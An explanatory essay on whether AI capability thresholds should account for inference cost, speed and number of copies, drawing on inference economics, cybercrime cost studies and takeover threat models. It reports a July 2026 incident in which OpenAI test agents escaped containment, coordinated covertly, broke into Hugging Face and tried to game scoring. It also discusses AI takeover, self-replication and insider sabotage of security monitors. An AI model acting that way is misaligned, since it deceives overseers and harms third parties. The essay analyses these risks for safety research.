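# Should AI capability levels count inference cost, speed and the number of copies that can run?

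## What does a capability level measure?

A capability level is a named step on a scale of what an AI system can do. One step could be "does an hour of a skilled programmer's work without help", and a higher one "does a month of it". Forecasters use capability levels to say what they expect of AI and by when. Risk analysts use them to say when a particular danger becomes possible, and AI companies write them into their safety policies. The simplest levels specify only a task. Some published definitions of advanced AI and some company policies also include what the task costs, how fast the system works or how many copies can run. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a level should include these factors.

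A threshold is a capability level that triggers a duty. For example, a company might promise that once a model can do a month of research unaided, the company will protect the model's files against theft by foreign intelligence services and delay the model's release until that protection is in place.

A capability threshold is normally based on a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. For example, a company might set its AI systems to work on AI research, which speeds up progress and gives the company more and better AI researchers, until it is soon running powerful systems that nobody has had time to test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes this feedback loop as a possibility some people have raised, but doesn't describe it ending in untested systems. It also estimates that the leading AI companies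 employ on the order of 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Ten AI researchers would add little to that workforce, while a hundred thousand would far outnumber it. This threat model therefore depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, which a capability level defined as "can do a researcher's job" doesn't specify.

### How one trained model becomes many copies

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model as often as they like. Each running session is an instance, or copy. (Engineers also use "instance" for the group of chips that holds one set of weights.) Two instances of the same model differ only in the text they are working on.

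A model reads and writes that text in tokens, short chunks averaging about three quarters of an English word. To produce each new token, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters in use. Inference compute is the total of these operations, and it excludes the computation used in training. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and estimates that it uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

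It would be natural to suppose that a hundred copies need a hundred times the hardware of one. They don't, and the reason matters for everything that follows about cost. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets it out for the simplest case, where the whole model fits on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) and the texts are short:

time per token = the larger of (p × N) / B and (2 × N × b) / C

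N is the number of parameters and p the number of bytes each one takes up. B is the speed at which the chip reads its memory, C the number of operations it can do per second, and b the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. The first term is the time the chip needs to read the weights. It reads them once per step, whether it is writing a token for one user or for each of a hundred users. The second term is the time the arithmetic takes, which grows with the number of users. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, extra copies add almost no time to each step.

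Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reading the model's weights on this chip takes about 5 milliseconds, so a single session generates around 200 tokens a second, at a cost of about $2.70 per million tokens. If a hundred sessions share the chip, the formula still gives each of them around 200 tokens a second, and the cost falls below three cents per million tokens.

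Real systems fall short of this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost of each token by a factor of 2.6. The formula predicts a factor of six, as long as reading the weights is still the slower part. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) lists other things that affect the cost of a token: the length of the text, how much of it the system has already processed and stored, the generation of chip, and what other users are requesting at the same moment. A cost per token therefore applies only to a model running on particular hardware at a particular load.

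### Speed, throughput, cost and price

Serial speed is how quickly one instance finishes a task. Throughput is how much work all the instances on given hardware finish per unit of time. The two can differ greatly. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a day's operating figures for its V3 and R1 models. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, while each server of eight GPUs produced about 14,800. These figures imply that a single server was generating roughly 700 answers at once.

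An operator can trade one for the other. Smaller batches and more chips per session make each answer quicker and each token dearer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running R1 on one of Nvidia's recent systems at $0.08 per million tokens when each user gets 39 tokens a second, and at $0.17 when each gets 50. That is twice the cost for about 28% more speed. (On an AMD chip at the slower of those speeds, the same model costs $0.89.)

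Spending more money also increases a model's speed only up to a point. As an operator splits a model over more GPUs, the chips spend more of their time waiting for each other, and past a certain number the model slows down. For the larger Llama 3 70B, Erdil calculates a maximum of 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s, ignoring cost, against 107 in a set-up that balances speed and cost. A buyer can, however, keep adding copies as long as there are chips to rent.

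Companies already sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Fast mode* describes an option that gives some Claude models up to 2.5 times the output speed at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to the same speed-up on GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the standard rate. Anthropic's wording uses "capabilities" in a sense that leaves speed out, which is reasonable when talking to customers but doesn't settle whether a safety threshold should use the word the same way.

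Cost is what the operator spends to run the model, and price is what a customer pays. The two can differ widely. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers over the day, which comes to $87,072 at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour. Billing every token at R1's list price would have brought in $562,027, about six and a half times as much. Competition is stiffer for the Llama 3 models, which anyone can host, and Erdil finds that companies serving them charge less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent. Prices also depend on what sellers think customers will pay. When Anthropic first offered fast mode, on Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate for a 2.5-fold speed-up, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. OpenAI now charges double its standard rate for as large a speed-up. A price list is therefore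 a rough guide to what it would cost the developer, or a thief with a stolen copy of the weights, to run a model.

For capability levels, the useful unit is the cost of a finished task. Even an exact cost per token isn't enough to calculate this, because models differ in how many tokens they use. *MALBO* (2025) gives the example of Qwen-3, which has a lower price per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but costs more to run through the same set of tests ($934 for Qwen-3).

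### The same score at different costs

Models with similar scores routinely differ in running cost by a factor of a few. In a comparison reported in *Gemini Takes the Lead*, GPT-5.2 scored 51 points on a general index of AI ability and GLM-5, whose weights are public, scored 50. Running the index cost $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $547 for GLM-5.

Much larger gaps occur too. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. People did the same puzzles for about $5 each. The dollar figures for o3 are uncertain, since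 ARC Prize estimated them from the list price of a related model and has revised them twice, but the ratio between the two runs is more reliable because it is based on compute.

o3 could score 85%, the mark ARC Prize had set for its grand prize, at $4,560 a puzzle but not at $26. ARC Prize's public leaderboard capped the total cost of a run at $10,000, so the cheaper run took first place and the more expensive one did not qualify. ARC Prize also began to require a measure of efficiency alongside every score. Later models have beaten both results (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 97.5% on the same test), but o3 is still a clear example. At the higher setting, o3 and a person could both solve most of the puzzles, but o3 cost about 900 times as much.

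A run that costs more can score lower. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a newer test made of small interactive games. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting, and 35.2% for nearly $50,000 with reasoning switched off. In a second set-up, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The cost of a capability therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

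### Models A and B

Suppose that two models, A and B, can both do any task that takes a skilled person an hour, equally well and equally reliably. Model A charges $2 for an hour of this work and model B charges $2,000. The $2 is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour-long debugging job for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would be paid $50 to $100. The $2,000 is high, but not absurd given what o3 has cost to run.

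Both models get the same mark on a test of 100 such tasks, but running the test costs $200 for A and $200,000 for B. If the level is defined only as "can do an hour of skilled work", both have reached it.

Suppose the owner of each model has $10 million a month to spend on running it. We can measure the result in human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI running time that does what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. A person works about 160 hours a month, so a month of one worker's output costs $320 from A and $320,000 from B.

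| | Cost of one hour's work | Hours of work for $10 million | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $2 | 5,000,000 | about 31,000 |
| Model B | $2,000 | 5,000 | about 31 |
| Software engineers | $50 to $100 | 100,000 to 200,000 | about 600 to 1,250 |

System A can do as much work as the staff of a large corporation, while B can do only as much as a small office, and its owner would have been better off hiring people.

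The example assumes that the ten-thousandth copy costs the same to run as the first, that there are enough chips to run every copy, and that the work splits neatly into separate hour-long pieces. It also leaves out serial speed, so the number of workers is not the number of copies. If one instance of A does an hour's work in 15 minutes and runs day and night, it finishes about 2,900 pieces in a 30-day month, and around 1,700 instances can do the work of the 31,000 workers. If each piece takes it four hours, the owner needs nearly 28,000 instances. The monthly bill and output are the same in both cases, but a person waiting for one particular answer gets it sixteen times sooner in the first.

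How much work gets done depends on the owner's budget as much as on the model, so the cost per task is not enough to predict it. An owner of B with $10 billion a month would also have about 31,000 workers, and an owner of A with $10,000 a month would have about 31.

There are three broad answers to whether A and B are at the same capability level. The first is to count only what a single instance can do, which puts them at the same level. The second is to include cost, speed and the number of copies in the level, so that A can reach a level that B does not reach until B becomes cheaper to run. The third is to base the level on a single instance and report deployment capacity separately, as the number of instances that a particular actor has the compute to run at a given speed.

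## Which threats need many copies of an AI, and which need one?

For $10 million a month, an owner gets the work of about 31,000 people from model A and about 31 from model B, although a copy of A is no more skilled than a copy of B. This difference matters more for defrauding a million people, which takes a great deal of cheap work, than for getting one engineer's password, which may take only one good conversation.

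The case for putting quantity first is that an AI only as capable as a person could become dangerous if somebody ran enough copies of it. Armies, companies and intelligence services already owe much of their power to the number of capable people who work for them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

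### Karnofsky's argument

The standard account of how AI could take over the world involves a system far more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, described an AI that could out-plan, out-persuade and out-invent everybody else. Karnofsky takes that possibility seriously but argues that the danger doesn't depend on it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI system can do anything that a person working remotely at a computer can do, about as well as a person does it.
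2. Training the system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky's rough figure is several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies can add to their own number. They can earn money to rent more computers, and they can find ways to run on less computing power.
4. The copies work together to overpower humanity. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons to other essays.
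5. People can't switch the copies off in time. The copies could win human allies, through deception, threats or honest bargains, who would rent servers for them. They could also keep up the appearance of normal work on a company's own machines.

If all of this holds, humanity would face several hundred million hostile AI copies with human skills. They would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1. Karnofsky compares them to a huge group of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even though they could never set foot on Earth.

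Premise 2 is about how much computing power each copy needs, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If each copy needed a thousand times as much, the same machines would run a few hundred thousand copies instead of a few hundred million, about enough to staff a very large company. If each needed a million times as much, they would run a few hundred. Each copy would be equally skilled in all three cases.

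Premise 4 is probably the weakest. Copies of a single model might cooperate because they share the same training, but models from different companies could have different goals, and even a small difference might make them rivals. Karnofsky replies that AIs built by similar methods will probably resemble each other more than they resemble people. He thinks cooperation is reasonably likely but doesn't claim to know. The same uncertainty affects his answer to people who expect a balance of power, in which AIs on humanity's side hold the hostile ones in check. He is right that this won't help if the AIs side with each other, but whether they would is the point in dispute.

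Another objection is that there would be warning signs. Karnofsky expects some, but points out that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. But defenders can start fighting quickly too, and almost everybody would have a reason to resist an AI takeover. A more mundane problem with premise 2 is that a developer might spend all its money on training and have none left to run the copies. Karnofsky thinks a company able to raise the money for a speculative training run could raise as much again once the system worked. That seems right if the system is a commercial success. It's less clear that a hundred million copies of one worker would get as much done as a hundred million different people.

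Karnofsky also considers a world in which companies deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thinks this might be no safer, because there would be a lot of computing power that anyone could rent or break into. A single escaped copy could use it to make more copies, which could earn money and pay for still more. If he's right, the number of copies that somebody could run is a better guide to the danger than the number a company is running today.

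### Threats that take a lot of work

Karnofsky's scenario is an extreme one. Most threat models are narrower, and they differ in how much AI labor they require.

| Threat | What one copy can do | What more copies add | What cost affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | One researcher's work | Faster progress | The size of the AI workforce |
| Mass persuasion | Persuade people one at a time | Reach | The number of people a campaign can afford to contact |
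| Small cyber thefts | Steal small sums | A larger total | Which targets are worth attacking |
| An AI that copies itself | Survive, if it earns enough | Growth and resistance to shutdown | Whether it can pay for its own hardware |
| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly enough for a catastrophe | Help for more attackers | Who can afford the help |
| Theft of model weights | Possibly enough | More attempts | Who can afford the theft, and who can run the model afterwards |
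| Sabotage from inside a company | Possibly enough | More places where it can happen | How widely the company uses the model |

The danger of automated AI research lies in its pace, which B's 31 workers would hardly affect but A's 31,000 might transform. Inference cost matters even to a company that owns its chips, because a chip running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiments or serve paying customers at the same time. Serial speed also matters, because research often proceeds in steps that depend on earlier results, and adding copies can't always shorten such a chain.

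A single brilliant copy could also speed up research, for instance by discovering a much cheaper way to train models, but a single copy only as good as an ordinary researcher would not.

Mass persuasion depends on the number of copies in a simpler way. Suppose a political campaign wants an AI to talk to 10 million voters for half an hour each. That's 5 million hours of conversation, which would cost $10 million at A's rate of $2 an hour and $10 billion at B's. The real cost could be well below $10 million, since an hour of conversation uses far fewer tokens than an hour of programming. If voters are free to talk for five hours a day and the campaign has 30 days, it needs to hold about 33,000 conversations at once. Extra serial speed would hardly help, because DeepSeek's users were already getting around 15 words a second in 2025, several times faster than most people read.

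The same skill can be dangerous even when only one copy is running. An AI that is unusually good at persuasion might talk one official into handing over a password, and that conversation would cost very little even on B. So "persuades people better than a professional does" could be a sensible threshold for threats that need one copy, but an incomplete one for threats that need many.

### Attacks that pay only when they are cheap

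Cybercrime offers the clearest evidence that cost can decide whether a threat exists at all. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) sets out the attacker's expected gain:

expected gain = p × V − C

A rational attacker goes ahead only if the target's value, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the attack. Spending more raises the chance of success but reduces the profit from succeeding. When the work requires skilled people, the cost is high, and most small targets are safe because attacking them would cost more than the attacker could expect to gain.

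Human attackers tend to look for flaws in software with millions of users, because only a large number of victims justifies the effort. This gives less widely used software some protection, which language models could remove, according to Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. An AI could look for thousands of easy flaws in products that have only thousands of users each. It could also read what is on each victim's computer and set a ransom to match, whereas today's criminals make the same demand of every victim. In May 2025 some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but Carlini and colleagues expected that to change as models became cheaper. The threat they describe therefore grows as prices fall, even if models become no more skilled.

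In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training program MATS, measured both the cost of using AI to find software flaws and the money those flaws would yield. They studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Because the money sits inside the program, researchers can calculate how much an attacker could steal through a flaw. The team ran AI agents (instances with tools and a task to carry out on their own) against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, in a simulation so that nobody lost any money.

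GPT-5 found two contracts that it could rob. The results were:

- **Cost:** $3,476 for the whole search, or $1.22 per attempt.
- **Revenue:** $3,694 from the two thefts, or about $1.30 per attempt.
- **Profit:** $218, or about 8 cents per attempt.

The search would have lost money if GPT-5 had cost 7% more to run. With an equally skilled model at a thousand times the price, which is the gap between A and B, it would have cost about $3.5 million to steal $3,694. These figures also leave out a real thief's other expenses, such as hiding the money.

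The thief could improve the margin a lot by choosing targets better, since most of the money went on contracts that yielded nothing. Models are also becoming more efficient. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If GPT-5's whole search became cheaper by the same proportion, the profit would rise from $218 to more than $2,600. That's a generous assumption, since the 70% comes from successful attempts by a different company's models.

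Even an expensive search can pay for itself if a few targets are large. In a separate test on contracts that real thieves had already robbed, Claude Opus 4.5 took a simulated $3.5 million by exploiting a single flaw. That amount would roughly pay for searching all 2,849 contracts, even at the thousandfold price. Low cost therefore matters most when the typical target is small. Speed also matters if several attackers are looking for the same flaws. Four days after the agents found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

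### An AI that pays for itself

The same calculation would apply to an AI that copied itself onto rented computers and supported itself. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it would have to make money, obtain computers, install working copies of itself and adapt when people tried to stop it. Once an AI could do all this reliably, shutting down its developer's servers would no longer be enough to stop it.

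At the rates in the last section, a server with eight GPUs costs $16 an hour, or $384 a day. A lone copy of a large model might need the whole server, and would have to earn $384 a day to keep running. If 700 copies shared the server, as DeepSeek's figures suggest they could, each would need to earn only 55 cents a day. The real saving would be smaller, because DeepSeek got its efficiency by spreading the work over a couple of hundred servers, and because agents on long tasks take up more memory than ordinary users. Still, a lone copy has by far the highest cost per unit of work, so an AI might be skilled enough to cover its server costs as part of a group but not alone.

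A self-copying AI would also need enough ways to earn money. GPT-5's profit from six months' worth of new contracts would rent that server for less than 14 hours. A second group of copies searching the same contracts would find the same two flaws and earn nothing. Ordinary paid work could support many more copies if the AI could get hired and cost less than its competitors. B costs far more than a human engineer, so a self-copying version of it would run out of money.

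*The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that all this would require an AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks. For comparison, it cites tests by METR, a research organization that measures dangerous abilities in AI, in which GPT-5 succeeded at half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Newer models can do considerably longer tasks. But task length measures the ability of a single copy and doesn't show whether that copy could pay to rent the computers it runs on.

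### Threats where one success is enough

Some catastrophes can result from a single act rather than many small harms. One person with a working biological weapon, for example, could start an epidemic. If an AI could guide an untrained person through the whole process, a single conversation with one copy might be enough.

Cost still affects who could have that conversation. Suppose the guidance takes 500 hours of expert-level work, which would cost $1,000 from A and $1 million from B. Governments could pay $1 million, but they can already hire experts, so B would add little to what they can do. Far more people could afford $1,000. The risk depends on how many people want to do such a thing and can afford to try, and a falling price increases that number even if the model doesn't improve.

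A cheap model also allows more tries. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 500. If each try takes an hour of skilled work, 100 tries cost $200 on A and $200,000 on B. An ability that looks negligible in a test with one try per task can therefore be a serious threat when an attacker has a large budget.

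Making many attempts only helps if failures don't harm the attacker and success is easy to recognize. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail in private as often as they like. But a thief who sets off an alarm on the first try may not get a second, and a would-be bioterrorist can't easily tell which of a hundred plausible sets of instructions is correct. In the last two cases, the reliability of one copy matters more than the number of tries.

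The theft of a model's weights is another harm that needs only one success, since a thief who has the file can copy it indefinitely. Suppose an AI attack on a developer takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, which would cost $20,000 with A and $20 million with B. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief and the attack has a 5% chance of success, the expected return is $50 million, so the attack is worth making with either model. But B's cost excludes everyone who can't put up $20 million in advance, which leaves governments and a few very rich organizations.

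The harm a thief can do with a stolen model can depend on how many copies the thief can run. A criminal gang with one rented server could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that a government with its own data centers could. The gang could therefore do much less harm than the government by flooding the market with cheap labor, but one server may be enough if the feared harm is a biological weapon.

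Sabotage by an AI inside a company is different because the company pays for the computing. A single copy with permission to change the right piece of software could disable a security monitor or tamper with the training of the next model. The risk depends on where the copy works and whether anyone checks what it does. Cost still matters indirectly, because companies use cheaper models in more places, and running more copies makes it more likely that at least one attempts sabotage. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting sabotage on any given day, a company with 100 copies would expect one attempt in about 27 years, while a company with 100,000 copies would expect one every ten days.

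### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of a large group of AI agents carrying out an attack, and it's a useful test of whether the number of agents matters. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.

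OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work without contact with the others or free access to the internet. Many of the test problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in a service they all used to install software.

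About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models cooperated. This gives some support to Karnofsky's fourth premise, although OpenAI made both models and had trained its agents to work together in certain cases.

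In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack. It advises other companies to expect attackers who try many approaches at once, share what they find and don't depend on the attention of human operators. These are all advantages of having many agents, but it is less clear from the record how much the attack depended on how many there were.

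Individual agents made the most important breakthroughs. On July 9, according to OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the machines that were supposed to contain them. On July 10, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, and early the next morning it found a way to read private files. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

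But these agents were the few that succeeded out of a great many. If only one agent in several hundred was going to find the way in, a company that ran a single agent would probably not have seen it happen. This is another case where more tries make a success more likely, so it requires many copies, but they don't need to work together.

The agents also did things a lone agent couldn't. Some ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own chances at the test, so that the others could learn from the result. A lone agent can't do this, because if the experiment ends its run, no other agent is left to use the result. The agent that started the message board also passed its notes to a newcomer with the same problem and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running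 agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

They caution that it's hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes fell into conflict. They never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, at least in the days the investigation covered. Much of their effort was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the test problems, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and adding more agents did not correct the mistake.

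Large numbers also made the agents easier to notice, but this didn't prevent the attack. On July 4, before the attack, an earlier group generated so much traffic that the shared service stopped working. OpenAI investigated and took the service offline, but its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents soon found a new way to communicate. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after it ended. Working out what the agents had done was also expensive: Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of AI time on about 1,300 agents' records, or around $300 per agent, and still had to rely on AI summaries they could only partly check.

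The evidence suggests that one capable agent may have been enough to get into Hugging Face's systems, though having many agents made it more likely that one would succeed. It probably took a group to spread through those systems as quickly as the agents did while also building tools and looking for new openings. A proper test would give the same model the same targets and the same total budget, once as a single agent that runs for a very long time and once as several hundred agents that can talk to each other. The tests that OpenAI was running in July scored each agent on its own problem, so even without the cheating they would have measured only what one agent could do.

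## Which definitions of advanced AI already count cost, speed or copies?

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely means an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", so the original definition included speed. The definition that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized among computer scientists, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't mention speed or cost.

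Since then, some writers have kept the simpler kind of definition, while others have restored cost, speed or the number of copies. The choice determines how to classify models A and B, which do the same work for $2 and $2,000 an hour respectively.

### Definitions of what one copy can do

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI by comparing it with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. To count as general, a system has to reach the grade on most cognitive tasks. The grades don't count cost or speed, so A and B would always get the same grade.

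"Levels of AGI" gives six principles for defining AGI, one of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If a definition required AI to have replaced a certain amount of human labor, laws, social attitudes and safety concerns could delay the milestone even if the system could already do the work. The paper makes the same objection to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because an AI only produces economic value once somebody uses it.

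This is a good reason to leave out laws and customs, but less clearly a reason to leave out cost. B's price of $2,000 an hour comes from the design of the model and the chips it runs on, which makes it look like a technical fact about the system. Morris and colleagues don't list running costs among the obstacles they want to exclude. They would accept a definition in terms of being "capable of substituting for labor", but B is a hard case for that definition because it can do an engineer's work, yet no employer would choose it over an engineer.

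"Levels of AGI" leaves cost out of its grades, which matters when it links those grades to risks. It predicts that Expert AGI will displace workers as more industries reach the point where machines can replace people. When an industry reaches that point depends heavily on cost, so the job losses could come well after a system earns the grade. The paper does recognize a similar gap between a system's grade and its performance in practice. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for its pictures, but suggests it may be only Competent in practice because most people can't write good enough instructions for it.

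The focus on potential has lasted. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates it in a survey of ways to classify AI agents, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels to propose a broader framework for comparing AI with human cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI with a person, but it counts speed. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10% of a total score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI. One of the ten is speed, which includes reading, simple arithmetic, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 scored 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, the same as GPT-4, and 57% overall.

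An AI that did everything perfectly but slowly would therefore get at most 90% and fall short of AGI, while one that was also fast could get 100% even if it cost a million dollars an hour. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", because a product can be worth billions without being generally intelligent (their example is the iPhone). Cost enters their reasoning in one place, where they regard feeding a model huge amounts of text as a poor substitute for long-term memory, partly because it takes so much computation.

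They also define several other milestones, including "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people. So they do think price matters, but they give it a separate milestone. "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without human input and produce markedly better AI, is the milestone that fits the threat in the last section that depends most on quantity. Its definition sets no cost limit or minimum speed, so an AI that took fifty years and a trillion dollars to produce its successor would seem to qualify.

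### Better and more cheaply than people

Two surveys published in 2017 used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for different milestones. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* defined it as a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of 352 AI researchers, used it to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

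The words "and more cheaply" are a cost clause, the part of a definition that requires the capability to be available at or below a stated cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* argues that this milestone matters because society would change profoundly if machines could do every task more cost-effectively than people. If A and B had the skills for every profession, both would count as HLMI under the first survey's definition, but B would not count under the second's until its price fell below a worker's wage.

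In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a much larger group about the version that requires machines to be cheaper than workers. They told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A definition can therefore include cost and still follow Morris and colleagues' principle, because it can require the machine to be cheaper than the worker without requiring anyone to have bought it.

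The survey also included 39 narrower tasks with no cost clause, such as folding laundry and writing a machine learning paper. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could build a system for it within a year. An AI that cost $1 million to run for each paper could therefore meet the paper-writing milestone while still being far from HLMI.

Some evidence suggests that respondents don't read such wording very closely. Grace and colleagues asked one group about HLMI and another about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones are almost the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap, but it can't come from the cost clause, which is in both questions. When answers to such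 similar questions differ this much, we shouldn't assume that two or three words about cost had much influence on either answer.

Summaries also tend to omit the clause. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues shorten the definition of HLMI to machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", and AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, repeats the short version when it cites the survey. A reader of either would think HLMI depends only on skill.

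Some definitions count cost indirectly, through profit. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. If the AI has to pay for its own computing, a model as expensive as B could run out of money before it earned any. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which also depends on what the AI costs to run. But profit depends on many other things, including competition and how well the company sells.

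Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might transform research and the economy, faced a related problem. An AI may have all the skills a task needs and still not do it, because nobody has connected it to the right software or reorganized the work around it. Davidson therefore calls a task "readily" automatable if two things are true:

- It would be profitable for organizations to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI could do the task.
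- They could make these changes within a year if they made it a priority.

The one-year limit resembles the one in Grace and colleagues' survey, but the profit condition adds the cost of setting up and running the AI. Oddly, this condition can exclude work that the AI could easily do. If AI became so good at research that every chip was worth more in a laboratory than in an accounts department, automating the accounts would no longer be profitable, so they would not count as readily automatable. The one-year limit is also long if important milestones arrive only months apart.

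Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has proposed a milestone with limits on both cost and speed. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually every task that someone can do remotely. It must also be at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. (He first required it to be twice as cheap as the experts, but loosened this because such an AI would itself change wages and the price of computing.)

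B, at $2,000 an hour, would meet the cost limit wherever the expert charges $400 or more, so this clause is much weaker than the one in HLMI. It may seem too weak for a milestone meant to mark the point where human mental work becomes obsolete, since a person who can do a job for a fifth of the AI's price would still have work. The best reply is that the limit applies even to the tasks the AI is worst at. AI abilities are uneven, so by the time an AI costs no more than five times as much as an expert on its weakest tasks, it would probably be far better and cheaper than people on most of the others.

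Uneven abilities also cause a problem for the skill requirement. An engineer who has run one chip factory for twenty years knows things about it that no newcomer knows, and jobs like that could keep an AI from counting as a TED-AI for years. Greenblatt now uses the term more loosely, for an AI that you would hire over any human expert if you set aside experience specific to the job. He says this is closer to Davidson's "readily" automatable.

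### Greenblatt's labor acceleration

For AI that falls short of TED-AI, Greenblatt uses a different measure, which he calls AI R&D labor acceleration. It compares the help an AI gives to an AI company with the help the company would get if its staff simply worked faster. It works like this:

1. Take an AI company whose staff have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.
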